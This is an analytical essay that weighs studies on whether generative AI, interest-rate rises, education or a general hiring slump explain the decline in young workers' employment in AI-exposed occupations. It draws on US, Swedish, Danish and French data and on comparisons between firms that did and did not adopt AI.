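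### The case for interest rates

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) argues that the interest rate rises of 2022 explain the decline better than AI does. The two economists, who both work at Google, use 238 million US job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025. Advertisements in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. Employment fell later because employers did not replace people who left.

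They also doubt that companies could have replaced beginners with AI so quickly. Almost half of the decline in young people's employment in software engineering and customer service had already happened by June 2023, but companies had only been able to build ChatGPT's model into their own software since March. In late 2023, fewer than 6% of businesses with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. That share was still only 12% in the third quarter of 2025. The survey may miss much informal use, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which nearly half of US workers use AI. But an employee asking a chatbot for help is a much smaller change than a company redesigning its junior jobs.

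Exposed workers are more likely to work in sectors that Iscenko and Curto Millet consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital. About 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed quintile. However, the other 62% of the most exposed workers are in other sectors. Job advertisements for exposed occupations also fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason. That drop shows that hiring in these occupations reacts strongly to bad news, but it followed a pandemic rather than a rise in interest rates.

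### Testing the interest-rate explanation

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept part of the argument about timing. When they compare jobs within the same firm, the decline among young workers in jobs exposed to AI becomes significant only in 2024, and they think other factors caused at least some of the earlier fall. A decline that starts in 2024 is easier to attribute to AI, but it is smaller than the decline in the headline figures.

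They reject the claim that exposed jobs are the most sensitive to interest rates, because they find, using estimates by the economist Gregor Zens and colleagues, that employment in exposed occupations responds less to rates on average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same research to argue that rate changes hit workers with easily automated tasks harder. Both can be right, because the tasks that were easy to automate before 2020 are not necessarily the ones that language models can do.

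Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the payroll result. In the panel of firms with records since 2018, the adjustment reduces the gap in young people's employment growth between the quintiles most and least exposed to AI from 17.9 to 17.8 points. In the panel that starts in 2021, it reduces the gap from 19.3 to 17.4 points.

The adjustment works only if the sensitivity estimates are right for 2022, and they may not be. They come from interest-rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflect effects on industries that produce goods. They also use broader occupation groups than the AI scores and do not distinguish workers by age. If the 2022 rate rises hurt software companies by reducing the money investors gave them, estimates based mostly on construction and manufacturing would miss it. The adjustment would then leave the result unchanged even if interest rates had caused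 part of it, so the 17.8 is weaker evidence than it looks.

In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker estimates how employment, hiring and separations in each industry respond to unexpected changes in monetary policy. He finds that industries highly exposed to AI are not particularly sensitive to these changes. Unexpected changes up to 2023 may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment by mid-2025, which would be at most 3 points of his 12% estimate. He finds no evidence that they explain the rapid drop in hires. The method counts only unexpected changes, so it may leave out the effect of expected rate rises.

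By contrast, Frank and colleagues find in unemployment insurance records that occupations exposed to AI lost their usual advantage as the Federal Reserve's interest rate rose. If they ignore interest rates, unemployment risk in exposed occupations appears to jump after ChatGPT's release. Once they let the effect of exposure vary with the interest rate, the extra change after the release is no longer significant.

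This shows how fragile an estimate becomes when it uses November 2022 as the only turning point, but it doesn't show that interest rates were the cause. There is only one national rate, and it was close to zero in 2020 and 2021 and high from 2023, so it does little more than separate the earlier period from the later one. The end of the hiring boom, or anything else that began to hurt exposed occupations in spring 2022, would fit the same path. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* also tried to isolate the effect of interest rates, but its measure was too weak to show whether there was one.

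### Sweden's seven-month gap

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, use the interval to separate the two events. They count 4.6 million advertisements on Sweden's largest recruitment site from January 2020 to February 2026 and estimate, in simplified form:

**log(advertisements) = occupation average + month average + a × (exposed, from April 2022) + b × (exposed, from December 2022)**

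Here *a* is the relative change in the most exposed quarter of occupations after the rate rise, and *b* is any further change after ChatGPT. If AI caused the decline, *a* should be close to zero and *b* negative. The table gives the estimates as percentages, first with the study's own exposure index and then with β.

| Exposure measure | Change after the rate rise | Further change after ChatGPT |
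|---|---|---|
| Swedish index | −12% | −6% (not significant) |
| Swedish index, allowing for a trend | −7% (not significant) | +2% (not significant) |
| β | −2% (not significant) | −9% |
| β, allowing for a trend | +3% (not significant) | −3% (not significant) |

With the Swedish index, most of the relative decline dates from the rate rise, which is the study's main conclusion about advertisements. With β, most of it dates from the release of ChatGPT. Lodefalk and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their index covers a wider range of AI, including image generation. The test can't settle the question because its result depends on the exposure score used, and neither result holds after allowing for a trend.

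Another of the study's results fits poorly with the interest-rate explanation. Between early 2022 and the months after the rate rise, advertisements fell about as much in less exposed occupations as in more exposed ones. The 12% decline is measured against an average that goes back to January 2020, so some of it may have happened before rates rose. Advertisements fell across occupations from April 2022, which makes interest rates a good explanation for the general decline in vacancies but not for the extra decline in exposed occupations.

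Lodefalk and colleagues use tax records covering every employee in Sweden to compare employment in more and less exposed jobs at the same employer in the same month. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, the employment gap between these jobs stayed close to zero throughout 2023, then reached 2.9% in the first half of 2024 and 5.5% a year later. The gap grew similarly for people aged 26 to 30, reaching 4.9%, but barely changed for those aged 41 to 49. The Riksbank's interest rate peaked in September 2023 and began to fall in May 2024, so the gap among young workers opened while rates were at or near their peak and almost doubled as rates fell.

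In a ProMarket article, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues add that the adjustment came mainly through hiring, and that separations changed only about a quarter as much. Their confidence interval for the 5.5% is narrow, from 4.9% to 5.8%, but a problem with the data makes the estimate much less certain than the interval suggests.

The register of occupations ends in 2023, so for 2024 and 2025 the working paper uses each person's last recorded occupation. The share of workers with no recorded occupation rises from about 10% in 2023 to 20% in 2025. Outdated records could make youth employment in exposed jobs appear to fall when it hasn't. For example, an insurer might have 40 young people in exposed jobs and 40 in others, and each year new recruits replace the 10 in each group who turn 26. If the records still list the 10 new recruits to exposed jobs under their student jobs in shops, the data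 will show 30 young people in exposed jobs and 50 in others, although the insurer still employs 40 in each. Older people change occupation less often, so the error would mainly affect the young.

Lodefalk and colleagues acknowledge that missing occupations account for part of the steep fall in their unadjusted figures, but they argue that outdated records of student jobs would hide some of the decline among young workers. The example suggests that such errors would exaggerate the decline, which appears just when the occupation data end. A Finnish study by Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen used nearly the same method and found no decline among young workers. The Swedish employment result is therefore suggestive at best until researchers can repeat it with up-to-date occupations.

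### Education: a rival cause or part of AI's effect

Adjusting for education changes the payroll estimate far more than adjusting for interest rates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the quintiles most and least exposed to AI falls from about 18 points to 9. The 95% interval for the adjusted estimate runs from roughly −20 to +1. In the panel of firms that starts in 2021, the gap falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant.

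Whether the 18 or the 9 is closer to AI's effect depends on why graduate occupations did badly. Suppose young people's employment changes as follows:

| Kind of occupation | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| Many graduates, high exposure score | −18% |
| Many graduates, low exposure score | −9% |
| Few graduates, low exposure score | 0% |

Comparing the first and last rows, without adjusting for education, gives −18. Adjusting for education means comparing the first two rows instead, which gives −9.

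If disrupted schooling during the pandemic made recent graduates less attractive to employers and caused a 9% decline in every graduate occupation, then education is a confounder and −9 is the correct estimate of AI's effect. But if the entire decline in both rows happened because AI can do much of what colleges teach, including work in the second row that the exposure score misses, then the adjustment wrongly removes half of AI's effect on the first row. The table is identical in both cases, so we could not tell which is true by collecting more data of the same kind.

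Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. The range allows only for uncertainty about education. If another cause also hurt exposed occupations more than other occupations with the same share of graduates, AI's effect could be smaller than 9 points.

Some evidence suggests that education isn't the whole explanation. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment grew in the jobs least exposed to AI and fell in the most exposed. A problem specific to graduates would not produce that pattern. But in occupations where more than 70% have a degree, employment fell overall and the exposure score made less difference. Frank and colleagues see the smaller adjusted estimate as a sign that the whole market for new graduates has weakened.

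The CPS allows a more direct comparison because it records each person's own education. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, limiting the sample to graduates only slightly changes the relative decline since 2022, from 11.9% to 11.5%. But the graduates-only estimate is not statistically significant, and the decline disappears with one of the two other exposure scores.

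Frank and colleagues also test whether AI has made particular college courses less valuable. They match 1.3 million graduates' online profiles to course descriptions from their universities and measure how closely each programme's content resembles tasks that language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates of programmes with more of this content found their first jobs slightly faster than other graduates. They should have had more difficulty if AI had made the content redundant. The difference is tiny, and the analysis leaves out anyone who did not find a job within three years, but the result does not support the idea that employers have stopped valuing AI-exposed knowledge.

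### Why a hiring freeze hurts beginners most

The US monthly hiring rate, averaged over twelve months, fell 25%, from a peak of 4.43% in spring 2022 to 3.32% in March 2026, according to the Economic Policy Institute. It fell by the same percentage between its 2006 peak and its low after the financial crisis. The decline since 2019 is smaller, about 14%, because 2022 was a hiring boom. Separations also fell, mostly because fewer people quit, which is why unemployment has not risen as it would in a recession.

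Iscenko and Curto Millet, responding to the first version of the payroll study, from August 2025, explain why a hiring slowdown shrinks the youngest group most. In an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year with no hiring or dismissals would shrink the group aged 22 to 25 by a quarter, because its oldest members would turn 26 and no new hires would replace them. The group aged 26 to 30 would stay the same size, because the people turning 26 would replace those turning 31.

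A partial hiring freeze works more slowly. If employers take on a fifth fewer 22-year-olds every year, the youngest group shrinks by 5% of its original size each year. After 43 months (November 2022 to June 2026), it is 18% smaller and the older groups are unchanged. The payroll data show a gap of about this size for the youngest workers and little for anyone over 30. A steady cut in recruitment can explain both the age pattern and the slow widening of the gap, even if employers have not replaced any young staff with AI.

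If employers had turned against beginners in particular, advertisements for junior jobs should also have fallen more than those for senior ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet find that in the most exposed occupations both fell in parallel from spring 2022, and that junior advertisements stabilised sooner. Frank and colleagues report that researchers at the New York Fed found similar declines for junior and senior roles. Lambert and Schindler, who classify advertisements by the years of experience required, found a shift away from beginners in exposed occupations, but remote work accounted for nearly all of it. The studies may disagree partly because their data sets define junior jobs differently.

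### The same pattern in earlier downturns

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* provides the best evidence that weak hiring can produce such a gap without AI. It applies today's exposure scores to government employment records from the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. The table shows how employment changed in the 21 states with complete records, both from before each recession to about a year or more after it ended and over the recent period.

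| Group | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–24, most exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Aged 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Aged 35–44, most exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Aged 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Triple difference | −15% | −18% | −16% |

Young people in these industries fell behind by about as much in the two earlier periods as they have now. In ordinary times the gap is smaller. For three-year windows between 2004 and 2019, excluding the 2008–09 recession, the same calculation mostly gave results between −8% and +9%. The recent gap is therefore unusual for an economy that isn't in recession, but typical of a hiring slump.

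After both recessions, older workers in exposed industries had lost jobs too. This time their employment has grown slightly, although the increase is small enough to be due to chance. AI could produce this pattern by replacing the work of beginners while making experienced staff more productive, but so could a slump in which employers stop hiring and keep their existing staff.

The industries that score high on AI exposure may be ones where beginners fare badly whenever business weakens. If exposure scores are shuffled at random among all industries, a gap as large as the recent one almost never appears. If they are shuffled only among industries in the same broad sector, a gap that large appears about 12% of the time. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the gap is linked to broad sectors than that it is linked to AI exposure itself.

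### How much weak hiring explains

In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), Rodgers and Kassens try to estimate how much each cause contributed to the deterioration. They relate people's employment status in the CPS to monthly conditions in their state, including the number of job openings and the demand for AI skills in job advertisements. The table shows their results for recent college graduates between April 2023 and December 2025, in percentage points.

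| | Employment rate | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change | −3.23 | +1.98 |
| Due to fewer job openings | −2.64 | +2.20 |
| Due to more AI-related openings | −0.79 | +1.68 |
| Due to less manufacturing employment | +2.22 | −1.60 |

The drop in job openings contributes the most in both columns. Among all 18-to-24-year-olds, AI-related demand accounts for about 45% of the fall in employment and a third of the rise in unemployment. These shares can add up to more than 100% because some contributions offset others.

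The figures make the division look clearer than it is. Rodgers and Kassens measure how often employers ask for AI skills, not how often they use AI in place of staff. If AI leads a firm to advertise fewer jobs, the method counts the harm as an effect of weak demand. It is also hard to see why a decline in manufacturing would raise graduates' employment by more than two points. The method probably picks up coincidental patterns across states and months as well as causal effects.

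The Economic Policy Institute concludes more firmly, from industry data, that a general lack of hiring is to blame, and it sees no sign of a structural change such as AI. Between 2023 and 2026, hiring rates fell less in the industries that employ many young graduates than in the economy as a whole. Employment in the information industry fell by 8.5%, but only 2.3% of young graduates work there. However, industry figures can hide changes in particular occupations. If a growing hospital group hired more nurses and fewer billing clerks, industry data would show only the overall growth.

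The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, by Ozimek and Goldschlag, finds that the share of 22-to-25-year-olds in work has fallen slightly more among those without degrees than among graduates. If AI were the main problem, graduates should also be doing worse than other young people. Non-graduates look a little worse still when students are left out. Unemployment rates give the opposite impression because many non-graduates have stopped looking for work.

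AI can do some jobs that don't require a degree, but there are too few of them to explain this. Customer service representatives made up 2.7% of employed people in this age group, and data entry keyers 0.2%. If AI eliminated a fifth of those jobs, young people's employment would fall by about 0.6%, not counting any non-graduates who lose out to graduates taking less skilled work.

Rodgers and Kassens find that the employment rate of new entrants to the labour market with at most a high school diploma rose by 0.8 points, while that of recent graduates fell by 3.2 points. Among Black entrants with at most a high school diploma, it fell by 6.3 points. These findings differ from Ozimek and Goldschlag's, but the studies cover different groups and dates, so they don't directly contradict each other. They do show that young people without degrees have had very different experiences.

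### What comparing occupations can and cannot remove

A general hiring freeze affects both exposed and other occupations, but comparing the two removes its effect completely only if both depend equally on new recruits. Exposed occupations depend on them more, because people in those jobs tend to start work later, so more of the 22-to-25-year-olds there are new. The invented figures below show what happens in the first year if every employer cuts hiring by a fifth and people leave at the same rate as before.

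| Group | New recruits each year, as a share of staff | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed jobs | 45% | −9% |
| Young, other jobs | 30% | −6% |
| Older, exposed jobs | 10% | −2% |
| Older, other jobs | 15% | −3% |

Young people in exposed jobs lose 3 points relative to other young people, even though the cut was the same everywhere. Subtracting the equivalent gap among older workers gives a triple difference of (−9 + 6) − (−2 + 3), or −4 points. The bias grows from 3 points to 4, so adding comparison groups does not always reduce it.

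But this kind of gap is small and eventually closes. If the cut lasts, employment in both groups of young workers falls towards 20% below its old level, and it gets there sooner in exposed jobs. With these figures, the gap between the groups peaks at just under 4 points in the second year and falls to 3 by the fourth. The gap in the payroll data was about 18 points after three and a half years and still growing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree, where the difference in starting age matters less.

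A hiring freeze that was equal across occupations therefore cannot explain most of the payroll gap, so hiring of young people must have fallen further in jobs exposed to AI than in others. Employers may have cut more deeply in those jobs because AI does some of the work, because their firms depended on low interest rates, or because they had less use for new graduates. Comparing occupations cannot separate these causes, because all three would affect many of the same occupations.

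## Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not

Comparing firms gives more direct evidence about AI than comparing occupations does. Two accountants can have the same exposure score even if only one of them works for a firm that uses AI. The hiring boom, the interest-rate rises and any change in accounting courses affected the whole occupation, so if firms that use AI cut junior hiring more than firms that don't, these shocks alone cannot explain the difference.

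The comparison still relies on the assumption of parallel trends, now between adopters (firms that took up AI) and other firms. That assumption is doubtful because firms choose whether to adopt AI. Estimates of the change in junior employment at adopters range from a 9% fall to a 12% rise.

### Opposite results for American firms

The 9% fall comes from *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025). The May 2026 version follows 65 million workers at 281,111 US firms, using online profiles and job advertisements from Revelio Labs. Hosseini and Lichtinger search almost 200 million advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then use a language model to pick out advertisements for someone to build generative AI into the firm's own work. They count the 10,433 firms that posted at least one such advertisement by March 2025 as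 adopters.

Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters relative to the other firms, by about 9% after six quarters. Senior employment had long grown faster at adopters and continued to do so. The result is about the same when Hosseini and Lichtinger compare juniors with seniors in the same firm, which rules out the effect of anything that affected the firm's whole workforce equally.

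Junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms because adopters hired fewer juniors. They hired 4.0 fewer per quarter relative to other firms, while 1.1 fewer left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as an 80% fall in hiring, but they divide by the average for all firms, about five junior hires per quarter. Adopters are much larger and hired about 15, so the fall is closer to 25%. The smaller figure is also consistent with the employment result, since a net loss of 2.9 juniors per quarter adds up to 17 over six quarters, or about 8% of the 226 juniors at an average adopter.

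In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) find the opposite. They identify adopters using data from Ramp, which processes businesses' card and bill payments. They count a firm as adopting AI when it first spends at least $100 a month on it for three months in a row. Of the 21,559 firms in the sample, 5,633 adopted AI. Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, and Simon works for Revelio, which supplied the employment records.

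"High-intensity" adopters are the third that spent the most per employee, and the rest are "low-intensity". The table shows average changes over the two years after adoption.

| Outcome | Compared with | Low-intensity adopters | High-intensity adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total headcount | Firms that never adopted | +6.5% | +12.6% |
| Total headcount | Firms that adopted later | −0.6% (not significant) | +10.2% |
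| Entry-level headcount | Firms that adopted later | −1.7% (not significant) | +12.0% |
| Entry-level share of headcount | Firms that adopted later | −0.5 points | +1.1 points |

The first two rows show how much selection matters. Low-intensity adopters seem to gain 6.5% compared with firms that never adopted AI, but nothing compared with firms that adopted it later. Adopters were already growing faster before they bought AI. The same was true of an earlier generation of AI. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 were larger and more productive than others, and that their employment rose afterwards.

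Firms that adopted AI later are a fairer comparison than firms that never did, because they chose AI too. But this comparison does not account for why a firm adopts in one month rather than another. For example, a start-up that has just raised money may hire staff and buy AI software at the same time. About 34% of adopters had venture capital backing, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted. In three of the 11 months tested before adoption, the headcount of high-intensity adopters already differed significantly from that of the comparison group.

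The size of the gain also suggests that something besides AI contributed to it. After 18 months, headcount at high-intensity adopters was about 32% higher than expected from the comparison. These firms had initially spent an average of $34 a month per employee on AI, and paid mean salaries of about $126,000. AI may have helped them grow, but it is more likely that many were about to expand anyway. They were also small, with an average of 27 employees, about ten of them entry-level, so a 12% rise in entry-level headcount is roughly one extra worker per firm.

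The two studies may disagree because they cover different kinds of firms. The definition of a junior cannot explain the disagreement, since both use the same seniority levels from the same supplier. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters average 546 employees. In the Ramp data, the low-intensity adopters average 193 employees and resemble those firms more than the start-ups do, and the entry-level share of the low-intensity adopters' staff fell slightly. AI could reduce the share of juniors at established firms while young companies that use it heavily keep growing.

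### Did the adopters over-hire?

Selection could also bias Hosseini and Lichtinger's estimate, but towards a larger decline. About 24% of the AI adopters in their sample are in the information sector, compared with 6% of other firms. If adopters hired too many juniors in 2021, they would have cut back in 2023 with or without AI.

Hosseini and Lichtinger reply that junior employment at adopters did not rise unusually before the decline. That is true of juniors as a whole, but in the occupations most exposed to AI, junior employment at adopters had risen by about 15% since early 2018, relative to less exposed occupations and to other firms. By early 2025 it had lost about half of that gain. We would expect this if adopters had over-hired juniors for exposed work. But senior employment in the same occupations kept rising, so a correction would have had to affect mainly juniors.

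Their estimates also allow juniors and seniors in each industry to follow separate trends. But the industries are broad. The information sector includes newspapers and telephone companies as well as software publishers, so these trends would not fully account for a slump confined to software. To check for an effect of interest rates, they test whether adopters reacted more strongly to unexpected rate changes between 2015 and 2021, and find no sign that they did. Neither check accounts for remote work, which may also have made firms more likely to adopt AI.

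The timing is a further reason for doubt. The decline began in the first quarter of 2023. Before then, only about 30 firms a month were posting their first AI advertisement, so fewer than one in 20 of the eventual adopters had posted one. Even by mid-2024, when the gap reached 9%, over a third still had not. Much of the decline therefore happened at firms that had not yet adopted AI by this measure.

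When Hosseini and Lichtinger instead measure time from each firm's first advertisement, junior employment is flat for the two years before it, starts to fall about two quarters afterwards and is 8% lower after two years. This is better evidence of an effect of AI, because the fall follows adoption rather than a calendar date. But it is hard to reconcile with the other estimate, because if later adopters were already losing juniors in early 2023, some decline should appear before their advertisements.

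### Fewer young hires in Denmark and France

The best test of whether firms that adopted AI caused the decline comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks and software developers. Their latest survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. Workers reported whether they use chatbots and whether their employer encourages this, provides its own chatbot or offers training. Data on monthly earnings, hours and occupations come from official registers and run to December 2024.

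Employment of early-career workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it did not fall more at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at those that don't. The two kinds of workplace did not differ in total employment, the wage bill, or whom they hired and lost. The result is the same where employers also provide their own chatbot and training. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out effects larger than 2% on average earnings and recorded hours.

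Work did change inside these firms. About 85% of chatbot users put the time they saved into other work, and some took on new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. An employer can use AI this way without needing fewer people.

Selection could hide a real effect of AI if adopters would otherwise have grown faster than other firms and AI held them back by the same amount. But the two would have to cancel out in hiring, departures and wages, and across occupations, which would be quite a coincidence. A more serious limit is that the registers stop in December 2024, when the models were much weaker than today's, so the study cannot show whether adopters have cut junior hiring since.

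*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, uses French data up to March 2026. It reported that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. But total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures for people aged 21 to 29. Both columns compare March 2026 with November 2022.

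| Occupations | Permanent hires | Permanent contracts ending |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed | −28% | −23% |
| Least exposed | −7.5% | −6% |

The fall in hiring amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the most exposed occupations. Employment may have fallen much less, because fewer people also left. If hires and contract endings in these occupations had both started at 100 a month, they would now be 72 and 77. That is a net loss of five a month, compared with 28 if contract endings had stayed at 100.

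The French study doesn't settle whether firms that use AI caused the fall, because it compares firms' employment across all ages. If a company with 1,000 staff employs 50 young people in exposed jobs and cuts their number by a fifth, its total employment falls by only 1%, which is easy to miss. The result is good evidence against large overall job losses at firms that use AI intensively, but much weaker evidence about beginners.

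### Who counts as using AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. Hosseini and Lichtinger identify 3.7% of firms as AI users. The Census Bureau found that 18% were using AI around the end of 2025, according to Kharazian and colleagues. The Atlanta Fed (2026) puts the share of US firms at 78%, based on reports from senior executives. In France, Genre and Parpais (2026) report that two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees use generative AI.

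These differences matter because a comparison shows the full effect only if every adopter uses AI and no other firm does. If the effect is the same at every firm that uses it, then, leaving selection aside:

**Measured gap = effect of using AI × (share of adopters that use it − share of other firms that use it)**

Suppose all of Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters use AI and 18% of their other firms do too. A measured gap of 9% would then imply that AI has an effect of 9 / 0.82, or 11%. If 78% of the other firms use AI, the implied effect would be 9 / 0.22, or 41%. An effect of 41% is implausibly large, given that many executives say AI has barely changed their staffing. Either casual use affects hiring much less than a deliberate project does, or part of the 9% comes from other differences between the firms.

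Job advertisements are a particularly indirect sign that a firm uses AI. A firm can buy chatbot subscriptions without advertising a job, and a firm that has stopped recruiting posts no advertisements, so it cannot count as an adopter. Ahn and Carollo's industry measure also relies on advertisements and has the same weakness. However, there is some evidence that Hosseini and Lichtinger's measure captures real use. By late 2024, the share of employees' online job descriptions that mention generative AI had risen by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters, compared with 0.7 points at other firms.

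Workers in the Danish survey reported their chatbot use directly, but the difference between workplaces is still limited. Where employers do nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers have used one for work and 7% use one daily. Where employers encourage use and also provide a chatbot and training, 93% have used one and 28% use one daily. If a workplace where everyone used a chatbot daily employed 10% fewer beginners than one where nobody did, and the effect were proportional to daily use, this 21-point difference in daily use would produce a gap of only about 2% in the number of beginners employed.

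Payment records are the most objective of the three and show when a firm began spending on AI. But they miss free tools and tools that employees pay for themselves, so the firms that Kharazian and colleagues count as later adopters may already have been using AI while they served as the comparison group.

### Effects on firms that do not use AI

AI could also reduce hiring at firms that have not adopted it. A manager who expects a tool to do junior work in two years may stop recruiting now to avoid layoffs later. Hosseini and Lichtinger offer this as a reason the decline began so early, and point out that mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and mid-2023. They cannot test the idea directly. If firms without AI also reduced hiring for this reason, comparing them with adopters would understate AI's effect.

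The Danish result is also compatible with an effect of AI if employers hired fewer beginners because they feared what AI would do, since early-career employment could then fall equally at workplaces that use AI and those that do not. But any cause unrelated to AI would produce the same pattern. The Danish study is strong evidence that the early decline did not come from firms replacing beginners with chatbots they already used, but it cannot distinguish a widespread fear of AI from a general slump in hiring.

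Executives in the Atlanta Fed's survey expect AI to lower headcount by 1.2% over three years, and French firms expect a moderately negative effect over the same period, according to Genre and Parpais. A 1.2% cut could be large for young workers if it fell mainly on them. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP payroll data, and just over half of that age group work in the two quintiles most exposed to AI. If the whole cut fell on these exposed young workers, they would lose about a fifth of their jobs.

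The comparison can also overstate AI's effect if other firms hire the people adopters turn away, just as graduates who settle for unexposed jobs widen the gap between occupations. This can explain little of Hosseini and Lichtinger's result, because adopters employ only about 13% of the juniors in their sample. Even if every junior adopters turned away found work at a non-adopter in the sample, junior employment at non-adopters would rise by only about 1%. The effect could be larger in a city or occupation where adopters do most of the hiring.

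Firms that use AI employ 13% of junior workers, so a 9% fall in their junior employment lowers the national total by little more than 1%. Even if all the missing jobs were in the most exposed quarter of occupations, junior employment there would be less than 5% lower. The 19% gap in the payroll data is far larger, though it measures something different. AI could account for most of that gap only if many more firms use it than the advertisements show, or if firms that don't use it have also changed their hiring.

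| Study | How it identifies AI users | Finding | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Job advertisements | Junior employment down 9% | Adopters may have over-hired or gone remote; misses informal use |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Payments | Entry-level employment up 12% at heavy spenders | Firms may buy AI when they are about to expand |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Survey of workers | No difference in early-career employment | Ends in 2024; many workers elsewhere also use AI; misses anticipation |
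| Bergeaud and colleagues | Survey of firms | No significant difference in total employment | Could miss a fall among beginners |

### Random and accidental differences in access

A lottery would solve the selection problem. Suppose a software company offered an AI tool to 500 of 1,000 interested firms, chosen at random. Firms that had over-hired, gone remote or just raised money would be about equally common among winners and losers, so a later difference in junior hiring would be due to the offer. Some winners would ignore the tool and some losers would buy another one, but researchers could adjust for that:

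**Effect of using AI = difference in hiring / difference in the share of firms using AI**

A lottery that offered AI to some employers and not others could show how using it affects junior hiring. If 80% of winners and 30% of losers used AI, winning would have raised AI use by 50 percentage points. If winners also hired 4% fewer juniors than losers, the estimated effect of using AI would be a reduction of 4% / 0.5, or 8%. Experiments that give AI to some workers and not others can show who becomes more productive, but not whether their employer then hires fewer juniors.

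AI was not assigned to firms at random, so researchers look for chance differences in firms' access to it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) study AI use between 2010 and 2023 based on the universities where firms had recruited in the past. A firm with old ties to a university that later produced many AI specialists could adopt AI more easily, whatever its need for junior workers. They find lower demand for work exposed to AI but little change in firms' total employment, because more productive firms expanded other kinds of work. The method works only if the old ties affect hiring through AI alone. It would fail if, for example, the same universities also supplied unusually good programmers.

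The first version of the Danish study, from April 2025, treated employers' chatbot policies as a kind of natural experiment, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). This approach is reasonable for studying individual workers, who seldom choose a job for its chatbot policy. It is less convincing for studying a firm's hiring, because the managers who set the policy also decide how many people to recruit.

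Even a perfectly run experiment that gave randomly chosen firms access to AI would miss some of its effects. Researchers would have to randomise access across whole local labour markets to count the people whom adopters turn away and other firms hire. The effects of managers' expectations about AI would be even harder to measure, because managers without the tool can read the same predictions as managers who have it.
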